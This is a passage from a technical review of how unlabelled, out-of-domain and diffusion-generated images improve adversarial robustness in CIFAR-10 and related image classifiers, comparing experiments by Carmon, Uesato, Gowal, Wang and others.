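Uesato and colleagues instead kept pictures whose keywords named a kind of CIFAR-10 object, such as a breed of dog, and ranked them by how confidently an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the keyword. They looked for near-copies of test images by comparing GIST descriptors, which summarise a picture's layout as a list of numbers, and removed about a million pictures. In an earlier version of the work they removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher in every experiment. Failing to remove near-copies can therefore raise measured robust accuracy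 by as much as some of the gains reported in this field.

The 80 Million Tiny Images collection is no longer available. Abeba Birhane, a PhD student at the Irish research centre Lero, found racist and misogynistic labels in it (Science Foundation Ireland, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, 2020). According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racial slur, and some pictures were pornographic and taken without consent. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed an automated procedure that took its keywords from WordNet, a database of English words, and said the pictures were too many and too small for people to check by eye. They apologised, withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. Researchers who do so cannot repeat the main experiments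 of 2019 with the same images.

### The gain on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues' network was 62.5% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 40 steps from each of five starting points. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for TRADES. Changing *β* in TRADES to increase robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy, whereas both rose with the extra images.

The published TRADES network has 34 layers, so Carmon and colleagues also trained their own 28-layer network without extra images. With the settings they had used for self-training, it overfitted and ended at 50.8%. With the TRADES settings, and with training stopped at the highest validation score, it reached 54.1%. The unlabelled images added 8.4 points over this better baseline. Early stopping had erased much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training, but the gain from unlabelled images remained.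 The network trained with those images showed no robust overfitting.

Distorting the existing images was no substitute for adding unlabelled ones. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, raised an overfitted baseline from 47.5% to 51.2%. AutoAugment, which combines many distortions and works well in ordinary training, left the same baseline almost unchanged at 47.4%.

The same 500,000 images raised an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and its robust accuracy stayed at zero. This fits the Gaussian model, where additional data matter mainly under attack.

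A better attack might still lower these robust accuracies, so Carmon and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a certified defence, which guarantees that no perturbation within a set limit can change the classifier's answer. Training uses random noise instead of an attack. At test time, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with a small chance of statistical error, that no attack within a certain ℓ2 distance can succeed.

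Certified accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher with unlabelled images across the distances tested. For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, it rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. Certification does not involve running an attack, so a weak attack cannot explain the gain in certified accuracy.

### What happens when the labels are removed

The 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10 have no human labels, so we can't tell whether such labels would have helped more than pseudo-labels. SVHN allows this comparison because its 531,000 extra images have labels that researchers can hide. Carmon and colleagues trained a smaller network on the 73,000 core images alone, on the core images plus the extra images with pseudo-labels, and on all the images with their true labels. They used both ordinary and adversarial training, with a perturbation limit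 of 4/255.

| Training data | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The additional images raised robust accuracy by 11.1 points with true labels and by 10.7 with pseudo-labels, so almost all of the gain came from the images themselves. In ordinary training, they added 1.6 points with true labels but only 0.5 with pseudo-labels.

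This is the cleanest evidence that robustness can improve without more human labels, but the conditions were favourable. The additional SVHN images are easier than the core ones, and the first classifier mislabelled only 1.6% of them. The perturbation limit was 4/255, half the usual one, because adversarial training on SVHN at 8/255 had given weak and inconsistent results.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

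Uesato and colleagues tested much smaller numbers of labels. Their method, unsupervised adversarial training, has two variants, which differ in what the network has to predict for an attacked, unlabelled image. With fixed targets, it has to predict the pseudo-label *ŷ*(*x*) from an ordinary classifier:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\mid x'\big)\right]$$

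Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to each label. With online targets there is no pseudo-label. The network has to give the attacked image the same probabilities that it currently gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{online}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\right]$$

The symbol *θ̂* stands for a copy of the current weights that the training step treats as constant. Without this constant copy, the network could lower the loss by changing its prediction for the clean image. When Uesato and colleagues trained without it and without pseudo-labels, the network learned to give all ten classes equal probability on the unlabelled images. Its predictions were perfectly stable, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

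The fixed-target variant is nearly the same as robust self-training, but uses the min-max loss of Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES. The best version, UAT++, adds the fixed-target and online losses, with a weight of 5 on the online loss.

In their main experiment, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated another 32,000 as unlabelled. Under a 20-step attack, the best method without unlabelled images reached about 32.5% robust accuracy. UAT++ reached 54.1%, 1.4 points below the 55.5% of a network that had all 36,000 labels. By these figures, the unlabelled images provided 94% of the improvement that labelled ones would have brought. Uesato and colleagues report 97.6%, which appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a perturbation limit of 0.01, robust accuracy was 66.0% without unlabelled images, 84.4% with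 UAT++ and 86.2% with all the labels.

Labels did start to matter when they became very scarce. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and to 47.7% with 1,000.

In a similar test, Carmon and colleagues hid most CIFAR-10 labels but kept their 500,000 extra images. With 8,000 labels, the network matched the robust accuracy of TRADES trained with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was about two points lower. But the classifier that selected the extra images was trained on all 50,000 labels, so these results relied on more than 8,000 or 2,000 labels.

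### Why did 500,000 images make a network worse?

In the experiments with few labels, the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Uesato and colleagues then used all the CIFAR-10 labels and added images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They measured robust accuracy with the 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, which takes much more computation. MultiTargeted tries separately to make the model predict each wrong class, and they ran it for 200 steps from each of 20 starting points.

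| Model | Layers | Extra images | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34 | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 70 | 200,000 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 106 | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

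In a 34-layer network, 200,000 extra images seem to add 5.1 points under the weaker attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. So part of the apparent gain was resistance to a particular attack. Uesato and colleagues found that on some images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, PGD ended in quite different places depending on where it started, a sign that the gradients were misleading.

The best model beat TRADES by 3.7 points under the MultiTargeted attack, and 2.9 of those points came from going from 34 to 106 layers. The table has no 106-layer network trained without extra images, so it doesn't show whether depth alone would have produced this gain. Uesato and colleagues turned to deeper networks because the 34-layer ones had trouble fitting the larger training sets, with low robust accuracy even on the images they had trained on. Extra depth might have helped much less with CIFAR-10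 alone, where the usual problem is overfitting.

The figure of 0.8 points is also a poor estimate of what the images contributed. UAT++ and TRADES use different losses, and no run applies the UAT++ loss to the 50,000 labelled images alone. The TRADES network is also wider, with a width factor of 10 against 8, so it has roughly one and a half times as many weights. The 200,000 images appear to add more than six points when the baseline is Uesato and colleagues' own version of plain adversarial training, which scored 47.10%, but that comparison also changes both the loss and the data.

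Uesato and colleagues attribute the fall from 53.35% to 48.99%, when the number of extra images went from 200,000 to 500,000, to a larger share of irrelevant pictures. They first filtered by keyword, which left about a million pictures for dog but only about 50,000 for a class such as deer or frog, before checking whether the pictures matched their keywords. To take 50,000 per class, they had to include low-ranked pictures in the scarce classes, and when a class still had too few, they repeated pictures at random. Carmon and colleagues searched the whole collection regardless of keywords, so they had more candidates for these classes.

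Irrelevant images alone probably don't explain it. Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the collection and trained a smaller network on each mixture. Keeping 80% of the selected images worked about as well as keeping all of them, and keeping half still gave a clear gain. With only random images, the gain almost vanished, but adversarial training did no worse than without extra data. The certified defence was more sensitive and lost accuracy when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant. But most random images resemble none of the ten classes. Images that pass a filter but show the wrong thing may do more damage, and the Gaussian analysis also leaves room for harm from data that resemble the wrong class.

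Network size alone cannot explain the drop either, since Carmon and colleagues successfully trained a 28-layer network on 500,000 images. A small network with a demanding loss, repeated images and a poorer selection of images could together explain it, but nobody has separated these causes. Clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the same run, more than robust accuracy did, which suggests the network learned the classes themselves less well.

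AutoAttack later provided a common test for both models. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for the network of Carmon and colleagues, 56.03% for that of Uesato and colleagues and 53.08% for TRADES. (It lists the Uesato model as a 28-layer network, but the clean accuracy of 86.46% is that of the 106-layer one.) The Carmon model beats TRADES by 6.5 points and the Uesato model by 3.0, so the gain from robust self-training was almost as large under this stronger test as before.

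Other leaderboard entries also suggest that extra data helps. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Its entry with extra data scores 60.04%, while its entry without extra data scores 56.17% despite using a deeper network. In a later comparison on a much larger network, external data added nearly nine points.

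### Does the quality of pseudo-labels matter?

Uesato and colleagues tested directly how much wrong labels hurt. They trained the labelling classifiers on one part of CIFAR-10 and used 20,000 other images for robust training, 4,000 with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. In another, they used labels from real classifiers, which had error rates between 48% and 7% after training on 500 to 20,000 images.

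Random label errors made little difference up to a rate of 20%, and at 50% they reduced robust accuracy by less than ten points. Robust accuracy was also nearly flat between real error rates of 7% and 23%, although real errors could be more harmful because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar pictures. Even at 48%, the network was 6.3 points better than the best one trained without unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, each additional point of real label error lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points.

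Uesato and colleagues argue that unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its answer stable under attack, and that an image with the wrong label can still do that. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), argues nearly the opposite, that the quality of the pseudo-labels decides whether the method succeeds.

Zhang, Han and colleagues kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated up to 46,000 other images as unlabelled. They trained a small ten-layer network on many combinations of pseudo-label accuracy and number of unlabelled images. More accurate pseudo-labels raised both clean and robust accuracy, and adding images helped more when their pseudo-labels were accurate. An ordinary classifier trained on the 4,000 labelled images got only about 73% of the pseudo-labels right.

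Their remedy, robust co-training, uses two labelling networks instead of one. Both train on the labelled images and are trained to agree on the unlabelled ones, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. To stop the two from gradually becoming identical, each also trains on adversarial examples made against the other. Co-training raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90%, depending on the number of unlabelled images. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, accuracy rose from about 82% to about 90%. The final classifiers were clearly more robust on both datasets, probably because of the better labels, since adversarial training itself was unchanged.

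The two findings are compatible because they cover different situations. An error rate of 27% is just beyond the range in which Uesato and colleagues found little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used up to 11.5 pseudo-labelled images for each labelled one, compared with 4 in the noise tests, so they had fewer true labels to offset the wrong ones. When all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are available, the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right on about 96% of test images, so better pseudo-labels would add little. Pseudo-label quality can limit results when labels are scarce, but it did not limit the record results of 2019.

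Other experiments show that stability accounts for only part of the benefit of unlabelled images. With 4,000 labels, UAT++ improved on the baseline by 21.6 points, while online targets, which use no pseudo-labels, improved on it by 12.9. When Carmon and colleagues used only the stability term for the same 500,000 unlabelled images, their 28-layer network reached 56.5% instead of 62.5%. They suggest that accurate pseudo-labels give the network a direct signal about the classes, and that its own predictions during robust training are too poor to replace that signal.

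### Images from less similar sources

Even Tiny Images matched CIFAR-10 imperfectly, and the mismatch reduced robust accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,000 labels but took the 32,000 unlabelled images from their filtered Tiny Images, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. That was still about 16 points better than using no unlabelled images.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the Gaussian analysis to this situation. It measures how far each class centre in the outside data lies from the matching centre in the original data, divided by the distance between the two outside centres. If this ratio is below a certain constant (at most one quarter), the number of unlabelled points needed for robustness grows with the dimension about as fast as it does for data from the original distribution.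 If the ratio is one half or more, the least favourable outside data lead to a robust error of at least 49%, about the same as guessing.

Outside data can help even when its classes differ from those of the labelled data, provided the same features matter for both. Deng and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, where eyes and ears help distinguish breeds of both animals, although in different ways. In their model, the learner uses the unlabelled points only to find which *m* of the *d* features carry signal, then trains on the labelled points with the other features removed. The number of labelled points needed then grows with √*m* instead of √*d*, apart from logarithmic factors.

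For a practical test, they searched Bing for terms related to the CIFAR-10 classes and within hours had 500,000 pictures, which they named Cheap-10. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with its labels only 68% of the time. Robust self-training with these pictures reached 58.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step attack. With the same architecture, Carmon and colleagues reached 54.1% without extra images and 62.5% with the same number of pictures from Tiny Images. The training runs and attacks were not identical, but the comparison suggests that pictures collected in a few hours of searching can provide more than half of the gain from a closely matched collection.

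Deng and colleagues also deliberately created a mismatch by adding random noise to the extra SVHN images before training on them. The noisy images improved robust accuracy, but the gain shrank as the noise increased.

ImageNet's pictures are labelled and mostly show different things from CIFAR-10's. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, adversarially trained a network to recognise their 1,000 classes, and then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for just five epochs. Robust accuracy was 57.4%, against 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, while clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 24.3% to 33.5%. Pretraining on unattacked images instead did not bring substantial robustness.

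Much of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 may have come from avoiding robust overfitting, because five epochs leave little time for overfitting to develop. On RobustBench, the pretrained network scores 54.92% under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% using plain adversarial training with early stopping and no extra data, though with a larger network.

Hendrycks and colleagues also removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 before pretraining. In a quick check with a smaller network, this lowered robust accuracy by only 1.04 points. Unrelated images barely helped in the self-training experiments of Carmon and colleagues, however, so how the images are used seems to matter. In pretraining, a picture of a teapot is labelled "teapot", and the network can learn from it how to recognise shapes under attack. In self-training, the same picture must be given one of the ten CIFAR-10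 labels, all of which are wrong for a teapot.

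## Can generated images take the place of real ones?

Generated images can take the place of real ones on CIFAR-10. In early 2023, the best network trained with images from 80 Million Tiny Images had 66.58% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Later that year, a network of the same design reached 70.69% with images from a generator trained only on the 50,000 original training images. But earlier generators were less useful than real images, and the best results also relied on much longer training.

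### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. During training it receives an image *x* to which the trainer has added random noise *n* of strength *σ*, and it has to recover the clean image:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|D(x+\sigma n,\,\sigma)-x\big\|^2$$

This is easy when the noise is weak, but when it is strong, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest squared error is then a blurry average of them.

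To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise *z* and removes it gradually. At each step it guesses the clean image, then moves part of the way towards the guess by lowering the noise from *σ* to a smaller *σ′*:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; D(z,\sigma)+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\big(z-D(z,\sigma)\big)$$

For example, lowering the noise strength from 10 to 8 keeps 80% of the estimated noise. The model's next guess is slightly sharper because less noise hides the image. Blurry shapes appear first and details later. Different starting noise leads to a different image. Some diffusion models also receive a class label at every step, so a user can ask for a frog or a truck.

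The formulas describe the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which Karras and colleagues published in 2022. It needs about 20 steps per image. The older denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) works on the same principle but is slower, and its images match the real ones slightly less well.

### The three-step method

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adapted robust self-training to generated images:

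1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set.
2. Sample images from the generative model and let the classifier give each one a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

The objective has one term for each source of images:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(\theta,\hat x+\delta,\hat y(\hat x)\big)\Big]$$

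Here *x̂* is a generated image and *ŷ*(*x̂*) is its pseudo-label. The weight *α* serves the same purpose as *γ* in semi-supervised adversarial training. In practice, *α* sets the fraction of original images in each batch, so with *α* = 0.3 a batch of 1,024 contains about 307 original and 717 generated images. With a million generated images, each original image still appears nearly nine times as often as each generated one. The experiments used the TRADES loss instead of the plain adversarial loss in the formula.

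Generated images improved robustness even when the classifier that labelled them was much less accurate. With a classifier that was right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images, a 28-layer Wide ResNet reached 60.73% robust accuracy. With one that was right only 74.47% of the time, it reached 58.15%, compared with 54.44% without generated images. This fits the earlier finding that wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm as long as the true labels of the original images are available.

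Many of the same researchers had tried the idea a few months earlier, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). They started with distortions of the original images, which had done little for robustness in earlier work, and found that some help if the final classifier uses a running average of the network's weights during training. The best was CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. It raised a large network's score from 57.17% to 60.07%. Using a million DDPM images instead raised it to 63.58%, and using both raised it to 64.20%.

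In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag and colleagues also used diffusion-generated images. Their 34-layer network reached 60.60%, about 5.5 points more than a network of the same size that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on the original images alone.

### One network, four training sets

The largest network in these papers is WRN-70-16, a Wide ResNet with 70 layers, a width factor of 16 and 267 million weights, over seven times as many as WRN-28-10. Three papers used it on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255, so we can compare their training sets on the same architecture.

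In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a model with and without the 500,000 Tiny Images pictures that Carmon and colleagues had selected. Gowal and colleagues (2021) replaced those pictures with 100 million images generated by a DDPM. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million EDM-generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

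| Training data | Epochs | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 original images | 200 | 512 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| plus 500,000 external images | 400 | 1,024 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| plus 100 million DDPM images | 2,000 | 1,024 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| plus 50 million EDM images | 2,000 | 1,024 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

An epoch here means 50,000 training images from whatever source, so 2,000 epochs take ten times as many images through the network as 200.

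**From the original set to external images.** The gain is 8.7 points, but the run with external images also used larger batches, a learning rate that fell smoothly instead of in sudden drops, and three original images for every seven external ones. On the smaller network, this mix scored 0.95 points higher than an even one. Most of the gain must come from the images. In ten repetitions of plain adversarial training with that smaller network, Gowal and colleagues (2020) measured an average of 50.8% without the external images and 58.4% with them. In the same study, weight averaging, the TRADES loss and a smoother activation function each added about 0.7 to 1.4 points.

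The DDPM images gave slightly higher robust accuracy than the external ones, but clean accuracy was more than two points lower, and training took 200 times as many images and five times as many epochs. With a million DDPM images, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.58% robust accuracy, compared with 65.88% in their own run with 500,000 external images. The million DDPM images therefore provided about three quarters of the gain from the external ones. The proportion was almost the same on WRN-28-10.

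The training set was effectively smaller than the figure of 100 million generated images suggests. Training ran for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images in total, and some of those were originals, so the network can't have trained on every generated image.

The last two rows, which compare DDPM and EDM images, share an architecture, batch size and number of epochs, so their 4.6-point difference is the best evidence of the effect of the images themselves. But other settings also changed. Wang and colleagues sampled their images by class, so the labels came from the generator rather than a separate classifier. They also used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. In their test on WRN-28-10, smoothing added about half a point.

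### Are generated images worth as much as real ones?

Comparing equal numbers of images gives a clearer answer than comparing record results. On WRN-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.05% with the 500,000 external images. Wang and colleagues reached 62.76% with 500,000 EDM images, although they trained for half as many epochs and with smaller batches. The recipes also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that EDM images improve robustness about as much as the same number of well-chosen images from Tiny Images. DDPM images clearly helped less.

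The supply of real images that resemble CIFAR-10 is also limited, whereas a generator can keep producing images of the same quality. Gowal and colleagues (2020) made new selections of the Tiny Images pictures that an ordinary classifier recognised most confidently. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 of these pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The second half-million brought no benefit, probably because those pictures matched the ten classes less well.

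The lead of 70.69% over 65.87% is still not a fair measure of how much better generated images are, because the record network trained for 2,000 epochs and the networks that used Tiny Images trained for 400 or 800. Longer training might also have helped with half a million real images, though perhaps not for as long as with 50 million generated ones.

### Does a better generator make a better classifier?

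Wang and colleagues tested whether diffusion models with a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) produce more robust classifiers. FID measures how far the generated images, as a set, are from the real ones, so lower is better. They varied it by changing the number of denoising steps, because an image made in five steps is much cruder than one made in 20. They did this for both a class-conditional EDM, which receives a class label, and an unconditional one. They trained each WRN-28-10 on the original set plus a million generated images.

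| Denoising steps | By class: FID | By class: robust accuracy | Unconditional: FID | Unconditional: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

The largest gain comes from replacing very crude images with good ones. Even the crude ones helped, since the same network scored about 54.4% without generated data. Differences beyond ten steps are small. Five repetitions of the 20-step class-conditional run varied by about 0.12 points, so its half-point gain over the ten-step run is probably real, but differences of a tenth of a point are within the variation between runs.

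Another test kept the trained diffusion model fixed and changed only the procedure for removing noise. As FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. Since the generator had learned from the same images in each case, this is good evidence that image quality itself matters.

Images with a worse FID can still lead to higher robust accuracy, though. The class-conditional images made in ten steps had a worse FID than the unconditional ones made in 20 (2.48 against 1.96), but led to higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). Better labels could explain this. A classifier with 96.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images labelled the unconditional images, whereas the class-conditional model generated each image for a given class.

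Wang and colleagues still used that classifier to select images for the class-conditional runs with a million images. They generated five million, scored each one and kept the top-scoring fifth of every class. For larger sets they kept every image, so those labels depend only on the generator.

FID is an even poorer guide across different types of generator. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained WRN-28-10 on a million images from each of four models, mixing them with original images in the best proportion for each:

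| Generator | Type | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 54.44% |
| VDVAE | variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | generative adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | generative adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network, such as StyleGAN2, learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but its images raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points less. A generator can get a good FID by producing images very close to the training set, which add little variety. Even blurry samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

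### How many images, and how much training?

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM-generated images to test how quantity affects robustness. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best epoch, which they chose using separate validation images, and at the last epoch.

| Generated images | At the best epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
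| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points to robust overfitting. With 200,000 generated images the drop was under one point, and with 500,000 there was none. With enough generated images, early stopping makes almost no difference, although it was essential for testing older defences fairly.

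Robust accuracy kept rising after overfitting had disappeared, but going from one million to 50 million images added only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow growth to the limited size of the network. The length of training is another likely reason. Each epoch of 50,000 images contained 35,000 generated ones, so over 400 epochs the network saw at most 14 million of the 50 million. The step from one to five million also added unfiltered images, so it does not isolate the effect of quantity.

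Longer training helped much more. With 20 million images and larger batches, the same network's best epoch reached 63.69% in a 400-epoch run, 65.66% in 800 epochs, 67.14% in 1,600 and 67.31% in 2,400. Without generated images, the best epoch came before the 90th whether training lasted 400 or 800 epochs, and the longer run was slightly worse. A large supply of generated images therefore improves the result at a given length of training and also makes long training worthwhile.

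Adding generated images also changes which other techniques are useful. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix added 2.9 points on WRN-70-16 without extra data but only 0.6 with a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images and found that none of the five more elaborate distortion methods they tried beat simple cropping and flipping. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point. Other researchers had designed one of the five specifically for adversarial training.

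Generated data also changed the effect of *β*, the weight in TRADES that normally trades clean accuracy for robustness. With a million EDM images, robust accuracy rose from 62.32% at *β* = 2 to 63.35% at *β* = 5 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy continued to fall. Settings that researchers tuned on the original training set may be poor choices once they add generated data.

### Other datasets and attacks

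CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 images. On CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 reached a robust accuracy of 30.03% with the original set, 33.49% with DDPM images and 36.88% with external images, so DDPM images provided only about half the gain from real ones. With 50 million EDM images, it reached 42.67%, more than with external images. The pattern was the same for ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, where WRN-70-16 reached 78.31% with DDPM images, below the 80.53% that Gowal and colleagues (2020) had reached with external images, and 84.86% with EDM images.

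On SVHN the gains were smaller but clear. WRN-28-10 rose from 56.83% to 60.90% with a million DDPM images and to 64.01% with 50 million EDM images. Generated data also help certified defences. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks whose design limits how fast their output can change, reports that generated images have added up to eight points of certified accuracy to some of these networks.

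All these generators learned only from the benchmark's own training images. An experiment on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, shows that the choice of training images for the generator can matter a lot. WRN-28-10 had 21.56% robust accuracy without generated images. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.40% with a million images from an EDM trained on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with a million from an EDM trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which TinyImageNet comes. Both classifiers trained for 400 epochs. Generated images made up 60% of each batch with the TinyImageNet EDM and 80% with the ImageNet EDM, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. The classifier probably benefited from the additional ImageNet photographs through the generator, although it never trained on them itself.

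### Learning from the inside of the diffusion model

In all of the work above, the diffusion model only supplies images. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier to form internal representations similar to the diffusion model's, a method they call diffusion representation alignment. To remove noise from a picture of a horse, the diffusion model has to pick out shapes and parts, which its intermediate layers represent as long lists of numbers.

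For each training image *x*, they add a small amount of noise and pass the result through the first part of a frozen diffusion model, which gives a list of numbers *r*(*x*). The classifier meanwhile receives the attacked image *x′* and forms its own list *h*(*x′*). The two lists differ in length and meaning, so a small extra network *P* translates the classifier's list into the diffusion model's format. The alignment loss is the negative cosine similarity of the two:

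$$L_{\text{align}} = -\cos\big(P(h(x')),\; r(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *L*_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, here TRADES, and *λ* is 1.2. Like the stability term in TRADES, the alignment loss penalises changes under attack, but it compares the classifier with a fixed outside target rather than with itself. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 4% longer. The classifier then runs as fast as before, because the diffusion model and the translating network are needed only during training.

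| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy without alignment | With alignment | Gain in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 4.56 points |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 1.20 points |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.73 points |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.05 points |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.78 points |

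ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small patches and processes them together. The gains with generated images are modest, between 0.55 and 1.27 points, but they appear in every row, and clean accuracy rises too. Repeated runs with alignment varied by less than 0.2 points in those rows. The gain is largest without generated images, which suggests the two ways of using the diffusion model partly overlap. But the networks also differ from row to row, so the table can't show exactly how the gain changes with the number of images.

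Alignment helped more against attacks not used in training. Huang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and also tested with ℓ2 ones. With a million generated images, alignment raised robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 66.70% to 69.19%, over three times the gain under the ℓ∞ attack.

For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is the same EDM that generated the images, so alignment brings in no outside data. A much larger model is not necessarily a better target. Aligning with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, raised robust accuracy to only 63.60% with a million generated images. Huang and colleagues also trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. Aligning with that network gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, lower than without alignment. The benefit therefore seems to come from the diffusion model learning to clean images,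 not merely from its exposure to noise.

Better training methods can also reduce the number of generated images needed. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one, UIAT, when both use the same 50,000 additional generated images. On CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 reached 36.20% with the new method and 30.98% with UIAT. The new method's result is slightly above the 35.65% that Wang and colleagues obtained from the same architecture with a million images. On CIFAR-10, none of these methods has yet beaten the network trained on 300 million generated images.

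## Why do generated images help if they add no new information?

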